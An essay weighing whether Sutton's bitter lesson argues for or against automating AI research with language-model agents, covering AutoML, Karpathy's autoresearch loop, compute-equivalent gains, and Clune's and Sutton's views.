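# Does the Bitter Lesson Count For or Against Automating AI Research with Language Models?

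## Sutton's essay, AutoML and language-model research agents

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge in the long run. It is named after a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning (training a program by reward) and later won the Turing Award. Since then, researchers have begun to hand parts of AI research itself to language models, the text-producing neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, and both sides of the resulting dispute appeal to Sutton. Doubters point to AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate machine-learning research by search, and expect growth in computing power to matter far more than whatever the language models find. Enthusiasts answer that language models are themselves the product of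 general methods and a great deal of computation.

### The essay of 2019

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases his claim on the exponentially falling cost of computation, a generalization of Moore's law. Massively more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, but most researchers work as if the supply were constant. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system, so they add it. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but he thinks they do in practice. Time devoted to one is taken from the other, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system until general methods no longer fit it well.

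He supports this with four cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching deeply through huge numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had worked on encoding how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, although learning mattered there as well as search. Programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is. In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, while others won with hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needed far more computation. In computer vision, early researchers looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Deep neural networks have since displaced these methods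 and keep only a few built-in notions, chiefly convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image).

Sutton draws four observations from this history: AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems; this always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher; in the long run it reaches a plateau and even impedes further progress; and the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. Sutton chose prominent examples and did not look for exceptions, so the essay is better read as an argument from experience than as a test.

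Sutton ends with two general points. The first is that general methods, which keep improving as they are given more computation, are powerful. Search and learning are the only two that seem to him to scale without limit. The second is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to write down how people think about space, objects or other agents. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find such complexity on their own. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he writes, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered.

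Sutton does not discuss automated research, so citing him on that subject extends his argument. He also says little about where general methods come from. But people had to discover self-play, hidden Markov models and convolution before extra computation could improve their results. Sutton acknowledges this for speech recognition, where computation helped once people had it and had also found a way to use it. His lesson is therefore about which discoveries last, and it does not imply that research on algorithms is worthless. An automated researcher might in principle make discoveries that last or ones that don't.

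### AutoML and neural architecture search

AutoML (automated machine learning) programs use search to choose a model's design or training settings. *AutoML in the Age of Large Language Models* (Tornede, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoML's purpose as helping data scientists find machine-learning pipelines that perform well on a given task by automating some or all of the work. One branch, hyperparameter optimisation, tunes the settings that a person would otherwise fix before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Another branch, neural architecture search, chooses the number and type of layers in the network and the connections between them.

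According to Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a system of this kind has three parts: a search space, which defines the layouts the program may consider; a search strategy, which picks the next one to try; and some way of estimating how well a layout performs. A simple evolutionary version, for a network that sorts photographs, goes like this:

1. Train a handful of small networks and score each on photographs it has not seen.
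2. Copy one of the better networks with a random change, for instance an extra layer.
3. Train the copy and score it in the same way.
4. Add the copy to the collection, drop the worst network, and return to step 2.

Zoph and Le used a more elaborate strategy in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A "controller" network writes a description of a new network, the system trains that network, and the controller learns by using the new network's accuracy on unseen data as its reward. Elsken and colleagues report that the search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI training runs) for three to four weeks, and they credit the work with making architecture search a mainstream topic.

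Architecture search uses the methods Sutton recommends, search and learning, and it can readily use more computation. But people still define the search space. Elsken and colleagues note that prior knowledge makes the search easier but also introduces a human bias, which may keep the program from finding building blocks that nobody has thought of. AutoML thus applied the bitter lesson only within limits set by human knowledge. Five years later, Tornede and colleagues observed that architecture search had yet to produce a ground-breaking new architecture.

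Large models brought a further difficulty, because every trial requires a training run. Tornede and colleagues calculate how long a search would take for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If the search program tunes ten settings and needs ten trials for each, it needs 100 training runs. At roughly a month per run on a thousand GPUs, the search would take more than eight years. In practice, researchers have to search on small models and hope that the result carries over to large ones.

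### Research agents

A research agent is a language model that proposes, codes, runs and interprets machine-learning experiments in a loop. A language model by itself only produces text, so to act as an agent it needs a scaffold, which is a hand-written program, with instructions, that organises its work. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes scaffolding as programs that structure a model's reasoning and direct the flow of information between copies of it.

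Scaffolds can be very small. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, released one in March 2026 that has only three files of any importance. One prepares the data and measures the results, and nobody changes it. Another holds the instructions, which a person writes. The last holds the complete training code for a small language model, and this is the file the agent edits. As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes it, the loop runs as follows:

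1. The agent, working from the instructions and the results so far, decides what to try next.
2. It rewrites the training code. It may change the layout of the network, the settings, the optimiser (the rule that updates the network's weights) or anything else in the file.
3. The new code trains a model for exactly five minutes on a single GPU, and a fixed test measures how well that model predicts unseen text.
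4. The agent keeps the change if the score has improved, discards it if not, and begins again.

That comes to about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

Karpathy's program clearly resembles the photograph example, and critics said that he had merely rediscovered part of AutoML. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, a report for Fortune magazine, quotes his reply that architecture search as it used to exist was "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. Both sides have a point, because the outer loop of proposing, training, scoring and keeping is old, but the proposals now come from a language model. *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 research tasks for comparing agents, classes Karpathy's program as a greedy hill-climber, and Elsken and colleagues had already listed hill climbing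 among the strategies for architecture search.

The evolutionary loop proposes random changes, whereas an agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what will help. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, lists three things a language model can draw on and a conventional search program cannot: an explanation in words of why an experiment crashed, background knowledge from its training, and the ancestry of each idea, meaning which configuration came from which. Li's agents were designing a collision detector for dashcam video, and his example of background knowledge is the expectation that video features should beat still-image features when the task unfolds over time.

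Conventional search programs and language models respond differently to crashes. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran conventional search programs on Karpathy's task and recorded a score of 100 whenever a run exhausted the GPU's memory. Lower scores are better, and a working model scores just under 1. A search program can learn from the score of 100 to avoid that region of settings, but it cannot learn what went wrong. In Li's system, a language model read the error message and proposed a patch, and 52 of 64 such repairs worked at the first attempt.

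Ferreira and colleagues gave the conventional programs a fixed space to search by extracting 14 settings from Karpathy's training code and choosing a range for each. A program confined to those settings can try any depth from 4 to 24 layers and any learning rate in its range, but it can't replace the optimiser, as an agent that edits the file can. The distinction is less clear than Karpathy's reply suggests, because a language model can also search a fixed space. Li's agents did most of their work that way, choosing among 108,000 combinations of components and settings.

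Research agents also share AutoML's trouble with scale. An agent can do a hundred five-minute runs on a small model overnight because each run takes little compute, but the large models that matter commercially take a lot. Karpathy, whom Kahn quotes, proposes that swarms of agents tune small models and then promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. Measuring how much of the improvement carries over to the larger models requires a unit.

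### Compute-equivalent gain

An improvement is usually measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Compute is the amount of computation used, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Suppose a model needs 10²⁰ FLOP of training to reach a certain score, but only 5 × 10¹⁹ with a better optimiser. The optimiser halves the compute needed, so its gain is 2.

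Davidson and colleagues used the measure to compare very different improvements on one scale, but they warned against reading too much into it. An improvement such as teaching a model to use a calculator may be equivalent to five times the compute on one benchmark but do nothing elsewhere, whereas more training tends to help on all kinds of tasks.

A single number also can't show whether the gain changes with the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function. If the old algorithm uses compute *C*, the new one reaches the same performance with *C*/*f*(*C*), where *f*(*C*) is the gain at that scale. If *f* is constant, an improvement found on a small model gives the same gain on a large one. Otherwise the gain is scale-dependent, and may grow or shrink as compute increases. A trick with a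 gain of 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP might have a gain of 1, meaning no improvement, at 10²⁴, while another that looks negligible in a five-minute run might be valuable in a very large one.

"Growth in compute will make the discovery unimportant" could mean that the discovery will lose its value, or only that it will look small beside everything compute has contributed in the meantime. People who invoke the bitter lesson do not always say which they mean. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a gain of 2 is worth about six months of waiting. But if *f* stays at 2, a laboratory that has made the discovery still gets twice as much out of the larger budget as it would have without it. The discovery loses its value only if *f* falls towards 1 as models grow, or if something better replaces it.

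### The two cases

The argument that the bitter lesson counts against automating AI research is that growth in compute will make research agents' discoveries unimportant, as it did AutoML's. Working faster will not prevent this, because agents need compute to test their ideas and will soon run out of it.

Pandey (2025) briefly makes this argument in *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*. He writes that the idea of AI endlessly improving its own algorithms "forgets the Bitter Lesson", and invites readers to have a few agents run training experiments and see how quickly they use up the available chips. Pandey's commercial interest is a reason to check the argument, though hardly a reason to dismiss it. His company, Periodic Labs, builds automated laboratories for materials science, and he presents better materials as the way to get more compute and energy.

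The argument that the bitter lesson counts for automating AI research is that research agents are themselves products of scale and general methods, so the lesson predicts their success. On this view, research by hand should fall behind, because an agent improves whenever its underlying model does and a human researcher's intuitions do not.

An earlier version of this argument predates language-model research agents. In *AI-GAs*, written within months of Sutton's essay and citing it, Clune (2019) argued that learned systems eventually replace hand-designed ones and that this would also happen to the machinery of machine learning. Part of his evidence was architecture search, which had just set records in image classification and which he expected to replace designing networks by hand. The reasoning that now favours research agents therefore once favoured AutoML, and anyone who relies on it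 today has to explain what is different this time.

The two cases can both be right. Agents might become better researchers than the people they replace, while the total gains from their findings might still be modest compared with the gains from growth in compute.

The answer affects how fast AI would progress if agents did the research. Compute and compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if training compute grows fourfold in a year and new algorithms bring a gain of 2, the combined effect is the same as eight times the compute. If agents raised the yearly gain to 10, it would be forty times. Better models might then make better agents, a loop called recursive self-improvement, which some people fear could escape human control. Kahn says Karpathy's experiment was not an instance of it, because the agent was tuning a much smaller model than itself. But if the gains shrink with scale, or if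 agents lack enough compute for experiments, progress will still be limited by the supply of chips and electricity, however many agents a laboratory runs.

The arguments come first, followed by AutoML's historical record, measurements of past progress, experiments with agents, and finally laboratory reports and economic models of research.

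## The argument that growth in computing power will overtake what agents discover

Set out in steps, the case against automating AI research goes like this:

1. The compute available for training models grows several-fold a year and will go on doing so.
2. In the long run this growth matters far more than researchers' clever improvements. (This is the bitter lesson, as people who argue this way read it.)
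3. What research agents discover will be clever improvements of the same sort, as AutoML's discoveries were.
4. Agents cannot make up for this by working faster, because they have to train models to test their ideas and will run short of compute for doing so.
5. Therefore what research agents discover will matter little beside growth in compute.

Only step 2 draws on Sutton. Step 3 relies on the comparison with AutoML, and step 4 is a separate claim about experimental compute (compute spent on trying out research ideas, as opposed to training the final model). The argument works only if "clever improvements" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3, which is not obvious.

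### Who has made the argument

Pandey comes closest to giving the whole argument. He was at OpenAI in early 2025, when a team there was mastering its reinforcement-learning tasks every few weeks by adding compute. He concluded that scaling is what fundamentally advances AI. In his view, researchers who still work on algorithms, architecture and data behave as if it were 2019 and nobody had discovered scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's compute and its performance. That covers the first two steps. For the fourth, he says that research is "compute-bound", but supports this only with his scenario of a few agents using up a supply of chips. He does not mention AutoML or give figures for how much algorithms and compute have each contributed.

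Pandey still wants AI to do research, but on chips, materials and energy, which he thinks limit compute. His example is the search for a material that superconducts at high temperatures. A language model trained on physics proposes a compound, a simulation or a robotic laboratory tests it, and the temperature at which it superconducts serves as the reward. A research agent follows much the same loop of proposing, testing and learning when it edits training code. Pandey therefore accepts that a language model can make discoveries, and objects only to the subject of the research. His essay, which ends by recruiting for his company, doesn't mention that an AI laboratory can use a better optimiser in its next training run, whereas a new superconductor would need years of engineering before it added to the supply of compute.

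Step 2 alone is much more common. In *Bitter Economics*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in November 2025, the investor Martin Casado says that Sutton's lesson is bitter because smart people like smart solutions, yet "compute overrides cleverness". TypeSafe AI's *The Bitterest Lesson* (2026), a company blog post, puts the lesson as "compute beats algorithms", but ranks good data and choosing the right task above both. Karpathy expressed a milder version in 2024, in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. He recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. GPT-3 changed that, and better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity". He added that this might not last forever, and two years later he released a program for automating the search for better algorithms.

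Other people have made the comparison with AutoML. The critics in Kahn's report for Fortune complained that Karpathy's loop was not new, which is a weaker claim than step 3, because an old method can still make valuable discoveries when something better directs it. Nobody prominent seems to have connected the AutoML comparison to Sutton's essay in print, so the five steps are partly a reconstruction.

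Some sceptics reach a similar conclusion with different arguments. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential because, as a laboratory adds compute and agents, more of their work is lost or repeated. He thinks agents will be good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful to people. The best researchers, in his view, get many scalable ideas to work together. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Neither argument depends on what Sutton meant, so a flaw in step 2 would not refute either.

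### One discovery and a steady stream

Suppose an agent finds changes that cut the time needed to train a small language model from 2.02 hours to 1.80, as happened in one experiment of 2026. On the same hardware, time is proportional to compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is 2.02 / 1.80, or about 1.12. If training compute grows by a factor *G* every year, then after *t* years it has grown by *G*ᵗ. Growth has caught up with a gain of *g* when *G*ᵗ = *g*, which gives

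*t* = ln *g* / ln *G*.

The growth rate of 4.1 comes from *Training compute of frontier AI models* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI. The estimate covers notable models from 2010 to May 2024 and has a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. With *G* = 4.1, the formula gives 0.082 years, so a laboratory that ignored the discovery would need to wait only 30 days for growth in its computing power to make up the difference.

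Now suppose that the agents make another discovery of the same size every month, and that the gains multiply. After a year the combined gain is 1.122¹², or about 4. Growth in compute contributes the same amount over that year, so the two together are worth about 16 times the original compute. Compute growth therefore overtakes a single discovery within weeks, but it does not overtake a steady stream of them. Step 5 needs the further claim that discoveries will come too slowly, because the small size of any one discovery is not enough to establish it.

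Whether agents make discoveries fast enough to keep up with computing power depends on how fast computing power grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 1.12-fold gain equals 26 days of compute growth, and twelve such gains a year fall a little short of a full year's growth. Other growth rates from the same page give quite different answers.

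| What is growing | Factor per year | One gain of 1.12 is worth | Gains of 1.12 needed per year to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 26 days | 14 |
| Training compute of notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 30 days | 12 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 46 days | 8 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 106 days | 3 or 4 |

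The last row matters because Sutton derives his lesson from the falling cost of computation, and 1.49 is the yearly factor by which chips have been getting cheaper for a given performance. Most of the fivefold growth comes from companies buying more computation. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is a little over 5. No company can go on multiplying its budget like that for decades.

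Growth may slow well before then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that such companies have been able to grow faster than the world's total supply of compute, but that once they hold a much larger share of it, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips. If their training compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, eight small discoveries would keep pace with it. The case against is therefore strongest while spending is surging, even though it is an argument about the long run.

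There are also reasons to doubt that the stream of gains would be steady. The calculation assumes that each gain adds to all the earlier ones, that it survives the move to large models, and that the agents do not run out of ideas. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tests the last assumption by comparing three ways of giving agents a bigger budget: running one for longer, running several side by side, and running several that build on each other's results. All three eventually stopped improving as the agents accumulated a history. When the researchers periodically wiped that history and restarted the agents from the best solution so far, the same budget produced results up to 39% better than a single agent's and up to 15% better than those of parallel agents. Restarting delayed the plateau on the study's four tasks, but the calculation requires much more than that, an equal gain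 every month for years.

Past progress gives no clear idea of what to expect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the adoption of a well-tuned Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably raised training efficiency less than tenfold in total. The imaginary agents, with gains of 1.12 times a month, would achieve about a tenfold increase in twenty months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all software progress, with an 80% credible interval from twofold to fiftyfold. That figure includes better training data, and some of it may be an effect of growing compute, since certain methods yield larger gains at larger scales. But if it is even roughly right, software progress has already been keeping pace with compute,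 with people doing most of the research.

### Human knowledge and algorithms

Even if discoveries came slowly, step 2 would not follow from the bitter lesson. In Sutton's examples, knowledge that people had written down about a subject lost to algorithms, from deep search to neural networks, and some of these were very clever. In each case one algorithm beat another, and the winner could make better use of a bigger computer, so "compute beats algorithms" misstates what happened.

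The misreading is common enough to have attracted corrections. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient model design, traces the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to Sutton's essay, but does not say whether Sutton or his readers are to blame. It accepts that scale is necessary but argues that scale alone cannot explain recent progress or tell researchers what to do next. The economist Joy Buchanan, writing for Econlib in February 2026, similarly thought that energy costs and data shortages would limit scaling, so AI would come to need "algorithmic cleverness, not just brute force". She offered this as a qualification of Sutton. A reader, Brent Buckner, commented that a call for better general learning algorithms is "in no way a refutation of the Bitter Lesson". He added that, with laboratories trying to automate AI research, people might do less of the work of developing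 those algorithms than she supposed.

Buckner is right about the essay, and the Transformer shows why it matters. The design, which researchers introduced in 2017, has no built-in rules of grammar. It uses a mechanism called attention to let each word in a text draw directly on the others, and it lets a computer process the words of a training text in parallel. The Transformer was both a human discovery and a general method. Growth in compute made it more important, because its advantage over earlier networks increased as people trained larger models.

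The case against therefore depends on what "clever improvements" means. If the phrase includes general methods such as the Transformer, step 2 is false. If it means only built-in human knowledge, step 2 matches Sutton's claim, but step 3 then requires evidence that agents will discover nothing better. Pandey offers none, and that limit is not obvious for a program that may rewrite the optimiser and the network.

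Not everything an agent finds will be a general method. An agent might write a special rule for handling dates, which is the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton expects general methods to outperform. It might also find that a certain learning rate suits a small network. That setting is neither built-in knowledge nor a general method, because it contains no theory of language or vision but may be useless for a network a thousand times larger. If growth in computing power makes such discoveries obsolete, the reason is that the agent tuned them to one size of model, and people who expect this should give that reason instead of citing the bitter lesson.

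The comparison with AutoML has a related difficulty, because people designed the spaces that its programs searched. *AutoML* (2019), a survey from the same year as Sutton's essay, concluded that the resulting designs had not escaped "the human design paradigm". *AutoSOTA* (2026), which presents a system of research agents and naturally favours them, calls this restriction AutoML's closed-world assumption. If the restriction is why AutoML's discoveries were minor, the bitter lesson explains the disappointment very well, but the cause is the human knowledge built into the search space. The lesson would then be to remove the restriction, which an agent that can change any line of the code has largely done.

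But removing the restriction is not enough. The 2019 survey describes AutoML-Zero, a project that tried to evolve whole learning algorithms from simple mathematical operations such as sines, cosines and averages. It arrived at two-layer neural networks, much simpler than the ones people were already designing. With so few assumptions, the program had an enormous space to search and little to guide it. Whether agents do better depends on how good their guesses are, and Sutton's essay gives no reason to expect those guesses to be bad.

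### Discoveries multiply the value of compute

Gains from discoveries and growth in compute multiply together, so one does not replace the other. Epoch AI calls the product effective compute. Suppose two laboratories each increase their compute fivefold over a year, and only the second has the discovery, which multiplies effective compute by 1.12. The first ends the year with 5 times its original effective compute and the second with 5.6 times. The second laboratory's lead is still 12%, and it has grown in absolute terms because it is 12% of a larger total.

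Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of that went on training that the discovery could speed up, using the discovery would save over $100 million a quarter. The company would probably spend the savings on more training. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has written that such savings "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", so a better algorithm tends to increase the demand for compute.

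This refutes the idea that growth in compute makes a lasting discovery worthless. It is weaker against the claim that discoveries are unimportant because they will account for a small share of total progress. That share matters to a forecaster who wants to know whether research agents will greatly change the speed of AI development, and it can be small even when a discovery is valuable to a laboratory. A discovery that speeds up the field by less than a month can gain a laboratory $100 million a quarter. Amodei has also said that every leading company regularly finds gains of this kind, often by a factor of around 1.2, sometimes around 2 and occasionally around 10. With compute growing fivefold a year, these are worth about six weeks, five months and seventeen months of growth respectively. To outpace compute, agents would have to find many gains of the smallest size each year, or just one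 of the largest.

### The compute needed to find a general method

A defender of the case against can accept all this and still rely on step 4. General methods last and multiply the value of compute, but finding and checking them may take more compute every year. If so, the discoveries would also depend on growth in compute, and a large workforce of agents with a fixed supply of chips would soon discover little.

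Josephson gives evidence for this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the main families of language models since about 2017 and tested several improvements on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three widely used techniques together gave a gain of about 3.5x even at that size. But he calls these "small peanuts" beside advances like the Transformer, which he credits with a gain of 10x to 50x in large models and little or none in small ones. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to advances whose benefit depends on scale, and concludes that laboratories needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them.

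In the leading comment on the forum LessWrong, where Josephson reposted the essay, a reader disputes that conclusion. The reader says that researchers found Josephson's three main examples in small experiments, which used about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, roughly a ten-millionth of a frontier training run. Those examples are the Transformer, mixture of experts (which uses only part of the network for each word) and multi-query attention (which saves memory when a model is running). Of the advances that Josephson classes as dependent on scale, his team tested only multi-query attention, and they measured its effect on training, which it was not meant to improve.

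This seems to me the better reading of those examples, because a benefit that grows with scale can still show up in small experiments. A researcher can train models of several small sizes, see whether the advantage widens as they get larger, and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of its compute. The commenter does admit that the examples are unrepresentative, since very large advances are easier to notice in small experiments than modest advances are.

 

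People who train the largest models are less confident about extrapolation. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Some ideas also depend on abilities that small models lack. Training GPT-2 to reason at length before answering would probably have been a waste of time, however many agents had worked on it.

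The history of the Transformer suggests that compute is not always what limits progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already recognised the value of attention. They still had to combine existing ideas, and Patel thinks persistent agents with wide knowledge will be unusually good at this. Inventions look easier in hindsight, but if Douglas is right, more researchers in 2015 would have helped even without more chips.

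How far step 4 holds depends on how much compute a test needs. If an experiment of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to judge an idea, a laboratory whose experimental compute grows fivefold a year can test five times as many ideas each year as the year before. But if a convincing test needs a thousandth of the final model's compute, and that compute also grows fivefold a year, the number of tests stays the same, and adding agents only leaves fewer tests for each. Better algorithms help somewhat, since one that doubles efficiency on small models also halves the compute needed for experiments that use it.

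When agents can run only a few experiments, it matters how well they choose them, and so far they have chosen poorly. *MLS-Bench* (2026) gave five agents a fixed compute budget and let them decide which experiments to run and at what size. Their results were generally worse than under the standard procedure, which gave them fewer options. Funding experiments does not guarantee a discovery either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time achieved at most 15% of the gain from one recent human innovation.

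Better judgement would ease the shortage of compute but not end it. The commenter who disputed Josephson's conclusion agrees that compute is a key input. By the commenter's rough estimate, cutting a laboratory's compute to a fifth would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 with human researchers and about 3.5 with fully automated ones, because automated researchers need chips to run on as well as for their experiments.

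## The argument that agents are themselves a product of general methods

People who expect research agents to succeed start from the same essay, but they apply its lesson to the researchers. For them, designing a network by hand is like writing chess rules by hand, a job that search and learning will eventually do better. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the long run, general methods that exploit growing compute beat methods that people design by hand.
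2. This holds for the design of AI systems as well as for tasks such as chess and speech recognition.
3. Language models are products of general methods and a great deal of compute.
4. A research agent consists mostly of a language model, so agents will go on improving as compute grows, and human researchers will not.
5. Therefore research agents will eventually design AI systems better than people do.

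Premise 1 is roughly Sutton's claim, and premise 2 comes from Jeff Clune. Premise 3 is the contentious one, and Sutton is among those who doubt it.

### Clune's reading of the history

Clune finds the same progression in many fields. Researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When this proves too hard, they write some of the parts and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. Once they have enough data and compute, they let the algorithm learn everything, and the result often performs better and adapts more easily to new problems. His clearest example is computer vision, where the middle stage, in which learning algorithms used hand-designed detectors, lasted until about 2012.

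Clune described most AI research in 2019 as manual work, in which researchers discovered the building blocks of intelligence one at a time. He listed more than fifty, from convolution to planning algorithms, and called the list very partial. Somebody would then have to combine them all, which he compared to the Apollo program. He proposed to automate both tasks with an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn its own network layouts, learning rules and training environments. He argued that evolution showed this was possible, because a remarkably unintelligent process had produced the human mind, although it needed unfathomable amounts of computation.

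Clune also argued, citing Sutton, that an AI-generating algorithm could easily use whatever compute became available, and that simple algorithms with this property tend to win in the long run. But he thought either this approach or hand design might reach general AI first, and he expected hand-designed systems to be more useful in the near to middle term. The Transformer, which people designed, fits that expectation.

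Five years later, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, applied the argument to the scaffolds around language models. They wrote that learned designs replace manual ones as compute and data grow, citing Clune's paper and Sutton's essay. As support, they pointed to AutoML, where architecture search had produced the best convolutional networks of the time, and to The AI Scientist, which automates a machine-learning research project from start to finish.

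Their own program, Meta Agent Search, has one language model write scaffolds for another. Its archive starts with hand-designed scaffolds. The first model, called the meta agent, reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes it as code. After the meta agent reviews the idea twice for novelty, the program tests the scaffold on sample questions. It then adds the scaffold and its score to the archive, whether or not the scaffold beat the others. On a reading test, the discovered scaffolds scored 13.6 points out of 100 higher than hand-designed ones. On a set of maths problems in several languages, their accuracy was 14.4% higher.

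At Stanford, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, also took the bitter lesson as a reason to automate this work, but they checked whether the growing archive helped. They compared three versions of the meta agent on four benchmarks:

| What the meta agent saw before each new design | Average score on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| (Best of the hand-designed scaffolds, for comparison) | 49.0 |
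| Every earlier design, as in Meta Agent Search | 52.2 |
| Only the seven hand-designed scaffolds | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 55.2 |

All three versions beat the hand-designed scaffolds, as Clune would expect. But the meta agent did worse when given all its earlier work than when given none of it. The discovered scaffolds also cost more to run. On two of the benchmarks, the best one recovered its design cost after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two it never did. Each version was run only three times, so the small difference between the last two rows means little.

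A meta agent that never sees its earlier designs cannot be learning from them, so its advantage over the hand-designed scaffolds must come from the language model's guesses and a test that picks out the good ones. Those guesses draw on the model's programming expertise, which Hu and colleagues gave as a reason for searching in code, since a search without it might be much less efficient. The models acquired that expertise from programs and papers that people wrote. The argument for replacing human design thus relies in practice on a large store of human design knowledge, so it matters whether such a model counts as a product of general methods.

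### What Sutton left to people

Near the end of the essay, Sutton writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". He means approximations of the outside world, so this is not a call to automate AI research, although it can sound like one out of context. A network that learns from photographs what a chair looks like already meets his requirement, even if a person chose every detail of its design. Sutton leaves the meta-methods to people, whereas Clune wants a program to search for those too.

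The essay's evidence does not cover that extension, though it is a natural one. A chess program can judge a position in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas judging a new learning rule means training a network with it. Sutton's cases also compare one program with another, while Premise 2 compares a program with a human researcher. Unlike a fixed body of built-in knowledge, researchers can search, learn from results and change their minds. Hand-written chess rules lost because they could not use a faster computer, but a researcher with a faster computer can run more experiments. Whether agents will overtake researchers therefore depends on how good the agents become, and a history of programs beating other programs is only indirect evidence about that.

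Sutton's next sentence asks for agents that can discover, not agents that contain what people have discovered. This is a bigger problem for the argument that the Bitter Lesson supports automating AI research with language models. Developers train these models on a vast amount of human writing, including much of the published literature on machine learning, so the models appear to contain human discoveries on a larger scale than any expert system did.

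### Sutton on language models

Sutton first answered the point at length in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview for Patel's podcast. Patel told him that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. He said they were clearly a way of using massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale much further. If that happened, language models would become another example of an approach based on human knowledge that lost in the end.

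Sutton uses "experience" to mean that a program acts, observes what happens and adjusts. The program needs a goal, because otherwise no outcome is better than any other. He thinks a language model learns what a person would say, not what would happen, and does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point, with experience added later. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then scaled up, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". He thought this was because people became locked into the approach they knew, but said he was speculating.

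About half an hour later in the same conversation, Sutton counted language models as evidence for general methods. He said that search and learning, once called "weak methods" because they lacked the power that built-in knowledge was supposed to give, had "totally won". He also named the success of neural networks at language among the surprises that had gratified him.

In May 2026 Sutton condensed the essay into 26 words. Later that year, he gave a version from memory in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*: ignore the distraction of human knowledge, and "focus on learning methods that will scale with computation". He added that "you need fancy algorithms", so long as they scale, so the lesson is not that compute beats algorithms. When an interviewer suggested that he was contrasting these methods with ones that scale with data, Sutton changed "data" to "human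 input". He objected to methods that depend on human input, not to data itself, which a program can gather without limit from its own experience.

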